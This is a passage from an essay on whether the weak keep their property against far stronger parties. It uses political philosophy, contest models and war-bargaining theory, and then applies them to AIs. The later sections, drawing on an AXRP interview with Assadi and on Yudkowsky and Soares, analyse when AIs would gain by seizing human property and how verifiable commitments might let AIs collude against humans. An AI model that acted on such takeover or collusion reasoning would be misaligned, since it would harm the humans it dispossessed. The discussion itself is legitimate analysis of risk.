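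A larger dispute is about whom the guilds served. Many had exclusive trading rights at home, which kept other people out of the business and gave members an income they would lose by defying the guild. *Social Capital and Collusion* challenges the favourable view of guilds that many economists have taken from the model. If guilds mainly worked as cartels, as critics argue, merchants protected themselves from rulers partly at the expense of weaker people.

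The merchants' power over rulers came from the goods they hadn't yet delivered. A ruler could seize one cargo, but then he might never receive another. Hanson's retirees would live on assets in their hosts' country, so they are more like a landowner, who can't threaten to take his field elsewhere.

### Equality as a condition of justice

Philosophers noticed long before game theorists that rules depend on what the weak can do to the strong. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mental ability. In his account, this equality helps to cause war, because people with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want. But it also gives everyone a reason to accept rules and a sovereign to enforce them, since nobody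 can expect to stay on top by his own strength. Hobbes derived God's right to rule, by contrast, from irresistible power.

His argument for equality depends partly on the weak being able to plot together, so it would not apply to someone who could detect every plot.

Hume considered what would happen without rough equality in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so inferior in body and mind that they could never resist us, or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. He also thought that they could have no property against us and would hold their possessions only by our permission.

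Hume thought this was plainly the position of animals. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians had tempted them to "imagine" that they stood on the same footing toward Indians as toward animals, and to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests he thought they were mistaken. If so, a stronger party may stop following the rules because it wrongly believes nobody can punish it.

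In Hume's other example, the men of any country had enough force, when united, to keep women from owning property, and in many nations they did. But Hume thought women were commonly able to break up this alliance by winning over individual men with charm and persuasion, and so to share in the rights of society. The women divided the stronger side, much as the leaders in Cason and Mui's experiment kept the responders apart by bribing one of them.

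He also thought that justice could come to cover more people. Rules that begin within a family extend to a society of several families, and then to several societies once they find it useful to deal with one another. On this account, a party outside the rules could come under them by becoming useful to the people inside, but it would also need some way to make those people feel its resentment.

In chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed "approximate equality" among the plain facts that explain why every legal system has certain rules. People differ in strength and intelligence, but no one is powerful enough to dominate the rest for long without help, and even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept a system of mutual restraint. If some people were immensely stronger than others and needed little rest, they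 would have much to gain from aggression and little from compromise.

Hart thought that relations between states illustrated the importance of rough equality better than any fantasy about giants. States differ enormously in strength, so organised sanctions, which work against most individual criminals, are much less reliable against a powerful state. International law has survived despite this, and Hart did not deny that it was law. Small states often survive beside large ones, sometimes because other large states would object to their conquest. But in serious conflicts a weak state can rely on legal sanctions much less than a citizen can.

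Approximate equality between individuals doesn't protect every group. Hart pointed out that a society has to offer a system of mutual restraint to some of its members, but need not offer it to all. Slaves may be individually as strong and clever as their masters, but if the masters cooperate and can prevent the slaves from doing so, the masters have greater force. The law can then be fully effective among the masters while also serving to keep the slaves down.

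### People who cannot contribute

Hume thought rough equality was a condition of justice itself, as well as a reason to expect people to keep the rules. David Gauthier accepted the consequences of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He defended morality as constraints that rational people would accept because each person gains when everyone accepts them. He argued that cooperation can benefit all sides only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement one another. Between unequals, the stronger side may do best by coercion, and then under his theory it has no reason to refrain. Humans, for example, benefit from horses without cooperating with them. Gauthier acknowledged that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality of this kind.

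His condition is less strict than equality of force because complementary abilities can also meet it. A doctor may be safe among people who could easily overpower her, if they need her skill and can't get good work out of her by threats.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories confuse the question of who makes a society's principles with the question of whom the principles are for. People with serious impairments may be unable to bargain over the rules, but it doesn't follow that the rules should ignore them. In her view, what we owe people depends on their dignity and on what they need to live a decent human life, not on what they can offer in return.

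Nussbaum's objection to Gauthier's account of what we owe one another is strong, but it doesn't change the incentives of a stronger party that cares nothing for dignity. Hume had already allowed that compassion might restrain the strong where justice did not. Nussbaum's principles can protect people who can neither help nor harm the powerful only if the powerful, or others who can influence them, accept those principles. The weak would then depend on other people's values, and Hanson hoped that law would make those values less important.

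Vanderschraaf's *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) addresses what he calls the Vulnerability Objection, which is that justice as mutual advantage denies its protection to those who need it most. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden, 2021) quotes a definition of the vulnerable as people "unable through their own efforts to contribute to the cooperative surplus". *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) explains that if justice requires sharing only with people who contribute more than they take, everyone else has no claim.

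Vanderschraaf replied with a repeated game in which some players can provide help and others need it. Suppose, for example, that helping someone lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. Able members sometimes need help themselves. Anyone who refuses to help, even when the person asking can never return the favour, becomes an outcast whom nobody will help in future. An able member who turns away a permanently disabled neighbour keeps 1, but may lose 5 the next time he is ill. If he thinks he is likely enough to need help later, he does better to help now. The able members enforce the practice on one another, so the neighbour can receive help even though he contributes nothing and punishes nobody.

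A group of self-interested people can protect members who have nothing to offer. But the same group could also settle on a rule that lets people turn away the permanently disabled without penalty. Able members would still help one another, while giving up less. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts Vanderschraaf's game as proof that protection is possible, but treats the complaint that protection is "merely contingent" as a separate objection. Showing that a protective equilibrium is possible won't satisfy critics who believe that justice requires equal concern for everyone in every situation.

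The game also requires that the able members can punish one another and expect to need help. A party that never fell ill and had nothing to fear from the others could refuse to help and lose nothing.

An agent may be able to contribute but unable to withhold its contribution. A plantation slave who produces far more than he consumes isn't vulnerable in Vanderschraaf's sense, but his master can take what he produces by force. The German merchants in Bruges had no army there, but they could withhold their trade by moving it to Aardenburg.

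## What ownership is worth when force is unequal

Suppose a stronger party has nothing to fear from the police or the neighbours, and wants no future trade with the owner. The owner can still fight for what she has. Her expected result from fighting is her fallback, the least she would accept in a deal. If nobody else will enforce her title, her property is worth that fallback to her, plus whatever more she can get by bargaining.

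### A contest for a prize

Economists often model such fights as a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock. Two sides want a prize worth *V*, such as a field or a factory. Each decides how much to spend on fighting without knowing what the other will spend, and neither gets its spending back. The stronger side spends *x* and the weaker side spends *y*, but the stronger side's spending counts *a* times as much, perhaps because it has better weapons. The stronger side wins with probability *ax*/(*ax* + *y*).

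Each side keeps spending until one more unit would add exactly one unit to its expected winnings. For the stronger side, another unit adds *aVy*/(*ax* + *y*)². For the weaker side, it adds *aVx*/(*ax* + *y*)². Both expressions must equal 1, so *x* equals *y* and the two sides spend the same amount. Substituting *x* for *y* shows that each side spends *aV*/(1 + *a*)².

The weaker side wins with probability 1/(1 + *a*), so it expects to win *V*/(1 + *a*). Subtracting its spending leaves *V*/(1 + *a*)². The same calculation for the stronger side gives *a*²*V*/(1 + *a*)². Together they waste 2*aV*/(1 + *a*)² on fighting. The table shows these amounts as percentages of the prize, along with the most that the stronger side would concede to avoid a fight.

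| Stronger side's advantage (*a*) | Weaker side expects | Stronger side expects | Wasted on fighting | Most the stronger side would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 83% | 17% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 98% | 2% | 2% |

As the gap in force grows, the weaker side's fallback almost vanishes. It falls from a quarter of the prize to a ten-thousandth.

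The saving from peace also shrinks. Evenly matched parties would burn half the prize by fighting over it, so they have a lot to gain from a peaceful split. When one side is a hundred times as effective, a peaceful split saves only 2%, and that 2% is all they have to bargain over. A weaker party that bargained brilliantly and captured the whole saving would still end up with about a fiftieth of the prize. If negotiating and policing the deal cost the stronger party more than that, it would rather fight. (A fiftieth of something enormous might be enough to live on, so this is worse news for protection than for subsistence.)

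In the model, people fight less when the odds are bad, but real people may not. *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, by Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, found that total effort in laboratory contests was greatest when the players had unequal abilities. The disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively compared with their opponents. So the waste may not fall as fast as it does in the table, and a stronger party that expects an aggressive response has more reason to settle.

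But fury has limited effect against a very large advantage. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the weaker side spends 100 fighting for it, far more than makes financial sense. If each unit the stronger side spends counts a hundred times as much, its best reply is to spend 9. It then wins nine times in ten and comes out 81 ahead on average. With a tenfold advantage, it would come out only 47 ahead.

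### When the poorer side fights harder

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) was more hopeful about the weak. In *The Paradox of Power*, he observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones, although one might expect the strong to grow ever stronger. He argued that this happens because poorer contenders have a rational motive to put a larger share of their resources into conflict. He thought this helped explain why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

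In a simple model, two sides divide their resources between producing and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, which they split according to how hard each has fought. The poorer side puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting, because it has little production of its own to lose and most of what it can win is the other side's output.

How much a side gains by fighting harder depends on how decisive fighting is. A side that fights twice as hard as its opponent gets twice as much of the pool when decisiveness is low, but might get sixteen times as much when it is high. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness is high enough.

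The next table shows an invented case in which the rich side starts with 300 units of resources and the poor side with 100. If they left each other alone, they would produce and keep 300 and 100. The first two rows use the low and high decisiveness just described. In the third, decisiveness is low, but each unit the rich side puts into fighting counts a hundred times as much.

| Conditions | Rich side spends on fighting | Poor side spends on fighting | Rich side ends with | Poor side ends with |
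|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low decisiveness | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| High decisiveness | 138 | 100 | 127 | 35 |
| Low decisiveness, rich side 100 times as effective | 16 | 100 | 267 | 16 |

In the first row, the two sides end up equal, but only because the rich side loses 200 of its 300 while the poor side keeps its 100. When fighting is highly decisive, the rich side's holdings grow from three times the poor side's to 3.7 times. When the rich side is also far more effective, it ends up with sixteen times as much and hardly has to interrupt its production.

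*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people, and the results supported the paradox. This is evidence about contestants who differ in wealth. It gives little reason to expect the same result for a party whose every unit of effort counts for a hundredth of its opponent's, because fighting harder can make up for a small budget much more easily than for ineffective weapons.

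### Allocation by strength alone

In the most unequal cases in the contest table, the stronger side takes nearly everything and hardly anyone fights. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a whole society like this. Everyone has a known rank in strength, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker one has without losing anything. An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if nobody wants something that a weaker person holds.

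Suppose three people live in a jungle with three houses. The strongest person takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes his favourite of the other two, and the weakest gets what is left. No one can get a better house by force. The allocation is also efficient, because any other would make at least one of the two stronger people worse off. This is true even if the weakest person hates his house.

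A market can produce the same result. In another example in the paper, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while merchants have gold and want houses. The richest merchant gets his favourite house, then the next richest chooses, and so on, so gold determines the order of choice as strength does in the jungle. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that, under standard assumptions, efficient jungle equilibria exist when people divide up many kinds of goods.

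These results depend on a limit to how much each person, even the strongest, can consume. The two economists defend this limit for consumption, because people can eat only so much, but accept that it is implausible for wealth, which people also want for influence and status. A stronger party that could always use more resources would leave nothing for the others.

The weak also do not join forces in this model. Hobbes thought that even the strongest man had to worry about plots among the weak, and a jungle where they could combine might look very different. Piccione reports that preliminary work on coalitions found that their stability is a subtle matter.

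Taking by force can also be inefficient when goods are used in production. Suppose the strongest person can heat her house with wood or peat and doesn't care which, while her neighbour's stove burns only wood. She may take the wood, so her neighbour goes cold with no benefit to anyone. The model also omits incentives to produce, which give a strong party a reason to leave weaker people something for as long as it needs their work.

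In his closing comments, Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise. When he lectures on it, he asks the audience to imagine a first economics class at the University of the Jungle, where the professor praises coercion with the same theorems that ordinary professors use to praise markets. He is not recommending the jungle, and he thinks our judgement of either system should depend on how people came by their wealth or power.

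He also notes that a stronger person can get a weaker one to hand over his goods without a fight if both know who would win. Peace between very unequal parties may therefore mean only that the weaker side has stopped defending its property.

### Bargains that a shift in power breaks

Fighting always wastes something, so two sides should be able to find a division that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one.

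Part of his answer is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't credibly share. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If the Russians had agreed with that estimate, they might have offered better terms. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing its plan to convince them would have weakened Japan's attack.

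The other part of his answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything. The problem is especially severe when power is about to shift.

Imagine two countries, North and South, that share land with a harvest of 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, the winner takes all the harvests from then on, but the fighting destroys a fifth of them. North has a 90% chance of winning if they fight this year, but only a 10% chance next year because South is arming quickly.

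If they fight now, 160 of the 200 survives, of which North can expect 144 and South 16. Both would do better under a deal that gives North 160 and South 40. North would take the whole harvest this year and 60 next year.

But South would not keep this deal. Next year it would get 40 by honouring its promise, whereas it could expect 72 from a war (90% of the 80 that survives). So South can credibly promise North at most 28 next year. Even if South gives up this year's entire harvest, North gets at most 128 from peace and can expect 144 from attacking, so it attacks. North can't credibly promise restraint either, because South can also work out that North would gain by attacking.

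A slower shift would save the deal. If North's chance of winning fell only to 60%, South could expect 32 from a war next year, which is less than the 40 it was promised. So South would keep its word, and North would have no reason to attack.

As Fearon points out, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. North attacks for this reason, not because it expects an invasion. Next year it would settle for as little as 8 rather than fight.

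South can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength, for example by handing over a fortress. Fearon suggests that the old European practice of "compensation" worked this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

According to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), bargaining in general breaks down if the amount a side can secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than peace would save. Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of everything and both sides care a great deal about the future. They will fight if the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − *d*), is greater than *d*. An increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough if war destroys 20% of everything, and an increase of just over two points is enough if it destroys 2%.

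The danger of this kind of war is greatest while one side is overtaking the other. Once the stronger side is far ahead, the weaker one has little left to gain by attacking and faces the problem in the contest table. Hanson's retirees would start in North's position. They could rely only on terms that their hosts would want to keep after catching up, whatever the hosts had promised before then.

Germany's leaders had a similar worry about Russia in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria too hard in the Balkans once it grew stronger, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon thinks this worry made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

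An advantage in striking first can also break a bargain. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't help them, because a killer need fear later punishment only if his victim survives to carry it out. In Powell's version, holding fire shifts power to the other side by giving it the chance to shoot first. If war destroys a fifth of everything and striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, patient sides can't keep the peace. Fearon suspects that such extreme cases are rare. Even in July 1914, when leaders apparently believed that attackers had a great advantage, they didn't reason like the gunslingers. Smaller advantages can leave peace possible, but they reduce the number of deals that both sides would keep.

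Sometimes the thing under negotiation is itself a source of strength, as a border region is. Each concession then makes the next demand harder to refuse, which might lead the side giving it up to fight at the start. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which the two sides nonetheless never fight, as long as each concession changes the military balance only slightly. The side making the demands always asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving in and going to war. A large jump, such as the loss of a crucial mountain pass, can still cause a war. Without such a jump, a weakening party can give up more and more of its land and never reach a point where it would have done better by fighting.

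### How much protection resistance gives

A common reply is that weak owners don't have to win a battle, because they can hide, burn crops, break machines and shoot at guards until taking their property is more trouble than it's worth.

The contest model supports this reply when the weaker side cares much more about the prize, because each side spends in proportion to what the prize is worth to it. If a village is worth twenty times as much to its residents as to an invader, the residents would spend twenty times as much on fighting, provided they have that much to spend. An invader with a tenfold advantage in force would then win only one time in three, but one with a hundredfold advantage would win five times in six.

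Civil wars show that an outmatched side can often keep fighting for years. Powell cites a count in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. By contrast, only six of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted at least five years. These figures don't show that the rebels kept their property, or even that they were much weaker than the governments they fought. Groups too weak to start a war would not appear in the count.

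Resistance can also be a warning. Fearon suggests that small states and groups, such as Finland against the Soviet Union or the Chechens against Russia, may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. This could make sense for a people who expect further demands and will survive to benefit from that reputation.

A stronger party will compare seizure with the alternatives. Suppose it could earn 100 a year by seizing a factory if nobody interfered, or 60 a year by trading with the owners. If sabotage and guards would cost it 50 a year, seizure would bring in only 50, so it does better to trade. The prospect of sabotage therefore protects the factory, even if the saboteurs could never win a battle for it.

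However, the stronger party might be able to remove the saboteurs permanently. Suppose this has a one-time cost of 200, and that the stronger party values next year's income at 90% of this year's. An income of 1 a year is then worth 10 in total, counting from this year. Trading is worth 600, and an occupation with sabotage is worth 500. Removing the saboteurs and running the factory undisturbed is worth 1,000 − 200 = 800. The threat of sabotage protects the owners only if removing the saboteurs would cost more than 400.

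The saboteurs' position is worse if the stronger party is patient. If it values next year's income at 99% of this year's, it would pay up to 4,000 to remove them. Patience helps to keep a strong party honest when others can punish it, but here it makes permanent removal more attractive.

Powell describes the same calculation between states that have to pay for their own deterrence. A country can arm every year to discourage an attack, or it can try to eliminate the threat and spend the money elsewhere afterwards. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely. He seems to have thought deterrence would work, but he feared that the cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and that the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could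 choose.

So the ability to do damage gives weak owners only limited protection. It works best when the stronger party wants something fragile that it can't run without them, and when it would have trouble finding them or driving them out. It protects the owners of an orchard better than people who live above a seam of iron ore, because an orchard burns easily, takes years to replace, and may need people who know how to tend it, while ore doesn't burn and an occupier with its own machines may be able to mine it without them.

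## Whether the strong spare the weak for fear of being next

People who live above a seam of iron ore may be unable to put up much resistance if someone stronger takes their land. They could still be safe if taking it would make the strong nervous about one another. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, bases his case for AI property rights on this possibility. He would give AIs with lasting goals of their own the right to earn wages, hold property and make contracts. *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a similar proposal, but on the expectation that AIs will go on wanting human labour. Assadi thinks his argument works even if they never need human labour again.

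### From Alaska to obsolete machines

Assadi starts by asking why the other forty-nine states don't take the property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. Taking it would be illegal, but forty-nine states are enough to amend the Constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. His answer is partly that other Americans like Alaskans, but mostly that if they did take it, everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and would work and invest less.

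The prize is also small for each taker, around $3,000 per person if divided among about 340 million Americans. Someone who owns $300,000 would lose on average if the seizure raised her own chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, noted that Alaskans own guns and would put up some fight, and that Americans from other states are in much the same position as Alaskans. Neither point might hold for AIs and humans who produce nothing. The example shows how fear of a precedent could work, but it involves people who already resemble each other.

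Assadi next argues that property doesn't depend on human feelings. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described hunter-gatherer bands in which a successful hunter has to hand over his kill. The others ridicule or shun a man who refuses, and sometimes murder him. Assadi concludes that respect for property comes more from the logic of coordination than from instinct, so agents with very strange tastes could respect property too. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips. It would rebel only if it expected rebellion to yield more paperclips, after allowing for the risk of failure.

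Assadi also expects AIs to differ in ability. On AXRP he imagined three grades, with A the least capable and C the most, in a world where humans no longer do useful work. If the AIs took everything humans owned, the A machines would notice that they were now the weakest group left. Filan objected that the A machines would still have jobs, so the AIs could choose to take property only from owners who don't contribute. Assadi replied that A will probably become obsolete eventually too, while still owning what it earned. A rule that allows taking property from those who no longer contribute would then apply to A. If every AI expects newer models to overtake it, every AI has a reason to oppose the rule.

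Assadi's historical example is Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor associated with the lines that begin "First they came". As Assadi tells it, Niemöller at first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that you protect yourself by respecting other people's rights. But Niemöller learned this late. As long as he expected the persecution to stop at a certain point, he did not fear being next and did not help the victims.

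### When seizure pays

The Alaskan sum is one case of a general test. A party gains by seizing property if:

gain > its own wealth × the added risk of being next

The added risk is the increase in its own chance of losing everything. (The test leaves out the cost of the seizure and the chance of losing the loot as well.)

Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and a group of equally rich AIs owns the rest. If the AIs split the human share equally, each gains *s*/(1 − *s*) of what it already has, however many AIs there are. Seizure is worthwhile for them if the added risk is lower than that.

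| Share of wealth that humans own | Seizure pays if the added risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

The AIs' temptation to rob humans therefore grows faster than the share of the world that humans own. Humans who own a hundredth of the world are safe if robbing them would add slightly more than one percentage point to each AI's own risk of being robbed, but this kind of fear doesn't protect humans who own half of it. The blog essay *On owning galaxies* disputes the belief that people will soon be able to trade their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. If humans held claims on that scale, the AIs would gain a great deal by cancelling them.

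Assadi expects AIs to earn higher wages than people, invest the money and eventually control most property, which would make the human share less tempting. But humans own almost everything now, so AIs with new property rights would start out poor. If they owned 10% and humans 90%, a seizure would bring each AI nine times its existing wealth, so even being certain to lose what it had before wouldn't deter it. While AIs were still poor, humans would need some other protection, such as AIs being unable to take human property or still depending on human work.

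The size of the added risk depends on what each AI expects the others to learn from the seizure. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of becoming useless while it is still rich, and that there is a 40% chance the others will treat the robbery of humans as permission to rob useless owners in general. Its added risk is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Humans who own a tenth of all wealth are then safe, because 20% is more than 11%.

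If a clear dividing line leads all the AIs to see humans as a special case, the 40% might fall to 4%. The added risk would then be only 2%, and seizure would be worthwhile, though not if humans owned just 1%.

Delay has a similar effect. If the AI won't be obsolete for twenty years and discounts the future by 5% a year, a loss at that date matters to it about 36% as much as the same loss today. A 20% risk of that future loss therefore deters it only as much as a 7% risk of an immediate one, so humans with a tenth of the wealth are no longer safe.

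### A strike by the weaker machines

Some AIs might be so far ahead that they never expect to become obsolete. On AXRP, Assadi suggested that they could still refrain from robbing humans, because doing so might frighten the weaker AIs they employ or trade with. Suppose human property yields 5 a year, and the strongest AIs pay the weaker ones 400 a year in wages. If seizing the property made the weaker AIs nervous and they demanded 2% more, the strongest AIs would gain 5 a year but pay an extra 8 in wages.

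Filan answered that the strongest AIs could rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors can't do this, so AIs may find conquest more tempting. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than fields. Weaker AIs who saw the attack coming could destroy the data centre they run on, leaving nothing to steal. He also thought that small, cheap models might always be best for simple, repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would just have to replace the ones they had robbed. Neither man claimed to know how hard computers will be to destroy once they are valuable enough to guard.

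The strike, like the German boycotts of Bruges, punishes robbery by a party that has no fear for its own property. It has the same weakness as the rest of the argument, because it works only if the weaker AIs believe that what happened to humans could happen to them. If they trust that being machines protects them, they will keep working.

Filan also worried about AIs that act alone. He imagined each having perhaps a 0.5% chance of taking something from humans, with the first theft making more thefts likely. If 100 AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one steals is 39%, and with 1,000 AIs it is over 99%. Assadi admitted this was somewhat concerning and suggested that the AIs might police one another, since a thief would be undermining a system they all use. They would have to do so quickly, and on behalf of a victim who might have nothing to offer them.

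### Three rival arrangements

Assadi acknowledges that none of this matters if AIs would gain more from different rules than they would lose by switching. He considers three possibilities: rights for a single dominant AI, rights only for agents with superhuman skill at coordination, and rights for all AIs but no humans.

A single dominant AI would have nobody to alarm and no economy to protect, so Assadi accepts that it could take everything, but he doubts that one will appear suddenly. The usual reason to expect this is a feedback loop in which AIs improve the software they run on. In the model he uses, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than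 the last. If *r* is below 1, progress fizzles out.

Assadi thought *r* for recent AI work was perhaps as likely as not to be above 1, though the estimates are very noisy. The recent gains also came with more chips and more data. An explosion in software alone would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips, and the AIs would have to produce their own data, which they can do for chess but not for geography. Around the start of 2026, he put the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%. He gave no calculation linking the two estimates, so the 5–10% is a personal judgement.

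If there is no explosion, Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because their abilities are so uneven. When he wrote, they could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. His broader point is that an agent with such uneven abilities has reason to trade with people for a while, and it acquires property under their rules as it does so. He thinks AIs will later be stuck with whatever property system descends from that period.

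In his view, property rights exist to solve coordination problems, so agents who could coordinate perfectly would also have no use for them. He argues that even fully rational parties fail to agree because they hide information and can't bind their future selves, the two reasons Fearon gave for war. He expects AIs to handle both obstacles better than humans do, but not to remove them.

He thinks a rule that recognises every AI and no human would need some special reason to catch on. People can divide the world in countless ways, and most of these divisions never cause a war. Coalitions might just as well contain both humans and AIs. He argues that treating AIs as slaves could make the line between them stand out. The rebel slaves of the Third Servile War crucified Roman captives, and in 1804 the Haitian ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French in Haiti. Giving AIs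 rights would remove that grievance and blur the legal line, but it would leave other differences in place, such as a machine's ability to copy itself.

### Hens, mice and pigs

Yudkowsky and Soares think the line between humans and AIs would be obvious to AIs. Their example of a farmer taking a hen's eggs, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, depends on the line being obvious. The farmer's neighbours see him take the eggs but learn nothing about whether their own eggs are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans didn't respect the property of dodos either, and until fairly recently often didn't respect the property of people from other cultures.

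They claim that the added risk in the test above is close to zero. An AI could then rob humans and remain a perfectly reliable partner to other AIs. All the AIs would prefer this to pretending that slow, weak creatures own most of the Earth, even if none of them hated humans.

They use the example of a city owned by mice to answer the idea that AIs will be stuck with the rules they inherit. They think laws that favour the mice can't last because the city starts so far out of equilibrium.

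The comparison leaves out the history that Assadi relies on. In the future he describes, AIs get rich slowly under the same laws as people, and their own property titles depend on those laws. A closer comparison would list the human residents' deeds in the same register as the mice's. To dispossess the mice, the humans would have to delete the mice's names without casting doubt on anyone else's title. That would be easy if only mice and humans lived in the city. It would be harder if the register also listed creatures at every level of capability between them, since each group could wonder whether its names would be deleted too.

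Assadi thinks animals are a poor guide because they can't understand an offer. He borrows a point from the writer Katja Grace, that ants could do valuable work such as cleaning the insides of pipes if only people could talk to them. AIs could make deals with humans, who can understand offers. On AXRP, Filan wondered whether people might still be like ants to a much more capable AI. There could be ways of doing business that people can't understand, just as ants can't understand wages.

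Assadi answered with the example of Amazon and an ice-cream seller. The seller might never understand Amazon's corporate structure, even after ten years of lessons, but he doesn't need to. He takes part in the forms of commerce he does understand, and he keeps his cart. Assadi added the condition that both sides began in the same property system. The reply works well for cases where one side understands much less than the other, but not for cases where one side could overpower the other.

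Filan then turned to pigs, which arguably do grasp the idea of not wanting to die. If fear of precedent worked across such large gaps, people would spare pigs so that future AIs would be more likely to spare people, but they don't. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect any rule against killing, so there is nothing to reciprocate. He added that most people have never considered that something might one day surpass them, while AIs will know from the start that newer AIs are coming. He also wondered whether the argument gave him a reason to become a vegetarian again.

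People who work on AI risk have considered that humans might be next, and Filan's impression was that a larger share of them are vegetarian than of the general population, but not a majority. This is weak evidence, since nobody counted and people avoid meat for many reasons. One person's diet also has almost no effect on how future AIs behave, whereas an AI that robbed humans might set a precedent in front of the agents it fears. Still, people who work on AI risk are a real example of intelligent agents who expect stronger ones to arrive, and most of them haven't changed how they treat the weak.

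### Whether machines would worry about retirement

Human retirees are a more encouraging comparison. They produce little and own a lot, yet workers don't rob them. Assadi says that a rule that only those who work may eat is bad for anyone who plans to retire, though he doesn't want to rely much on the analogy because people have special norms about the old. Retirees also vote, and many have children who would object if they were robbed.

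As in Vanderschraaf's game, the mechanism depends on the strong expecting to be weak later. Every human worker who lives long enough grows old, but an AI might not. Filan pointed out that people who build AIs to work would prefer ones that don't want to retire, and that engineers could make AIs easy to upgrade. An AI that expects an upgrade whenever it falls behind has less to fear from a rule that disadvantages the obsolete.

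Assadi asked why humans couldn't also be upgraded, perhaps as digital copies of their brains, and so remain useful. Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder than upgrading AIs, because brains didn't evolve to be easy to modify. Assadi replied that it only has to be possible at a reasonable cost, even if upgrading AIs is cheaper.

An AI that wants paperclips and nothing for itself could also avoid the retiree's position by giving its wealth to a newer model that wants them too. It would then lose nothing under a rule against useless owners. But it would have to trust the newer model's aims, and it would still lose out if its wealth were seized before the handover. The fear of obsolescence therefore restrains AIs most when they care about their own future consumption, can't be upgraded cheaply and have no successor they trust.

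### Promises that machines could check

The argument so far assumes that each AI has to guess what the others would do after a seizure. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may not need to guess, because they might be able to inspect each other's minds. If existing minds are too hard to read, AIs might redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or two AIs could supervise the building of a third that both trust to act for them. This would take a lot of work, but unbreakable promises would make many new deals possible.

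One of those deals would be for the AIs to take everything humans own and never steal from each other. If each AI could confirm that the others would keep both parts, taking from humans would not set a dangerous precedent. The added risk in the test would then be close to zero, however many AIs there were and however gradually their abilities varied.

Assadi calls the jointly built enforcers "treaty bots" and finds them the most intriguing of these ideas. But one party might hide a back door in the enforcer while building it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to find it. He also doubts that sharing source code would settle much, because today's AIs are neural networks whose workings are opaque even to themselves. Filan thought AIs would still have advantages over humans, since they could compare complete records of how each was trained and run accurate simulations of a possible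 partner. Assadi agreed, saying on AXRP that he would like to run a future business partner through a thousand scenarios to see if the partner would defraud him.

Back doors are a serious problem for AIs of unequal skill, because the weaker one has more reason to suspect a trap. So the technology might first produce firm deals among a few closely matched AIs, and leave weaker AIs with the same worries as humans. Some of the fear Assadi relies on would then remain, but among the agents least able to act on it.

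### Coalitions that dare not purge

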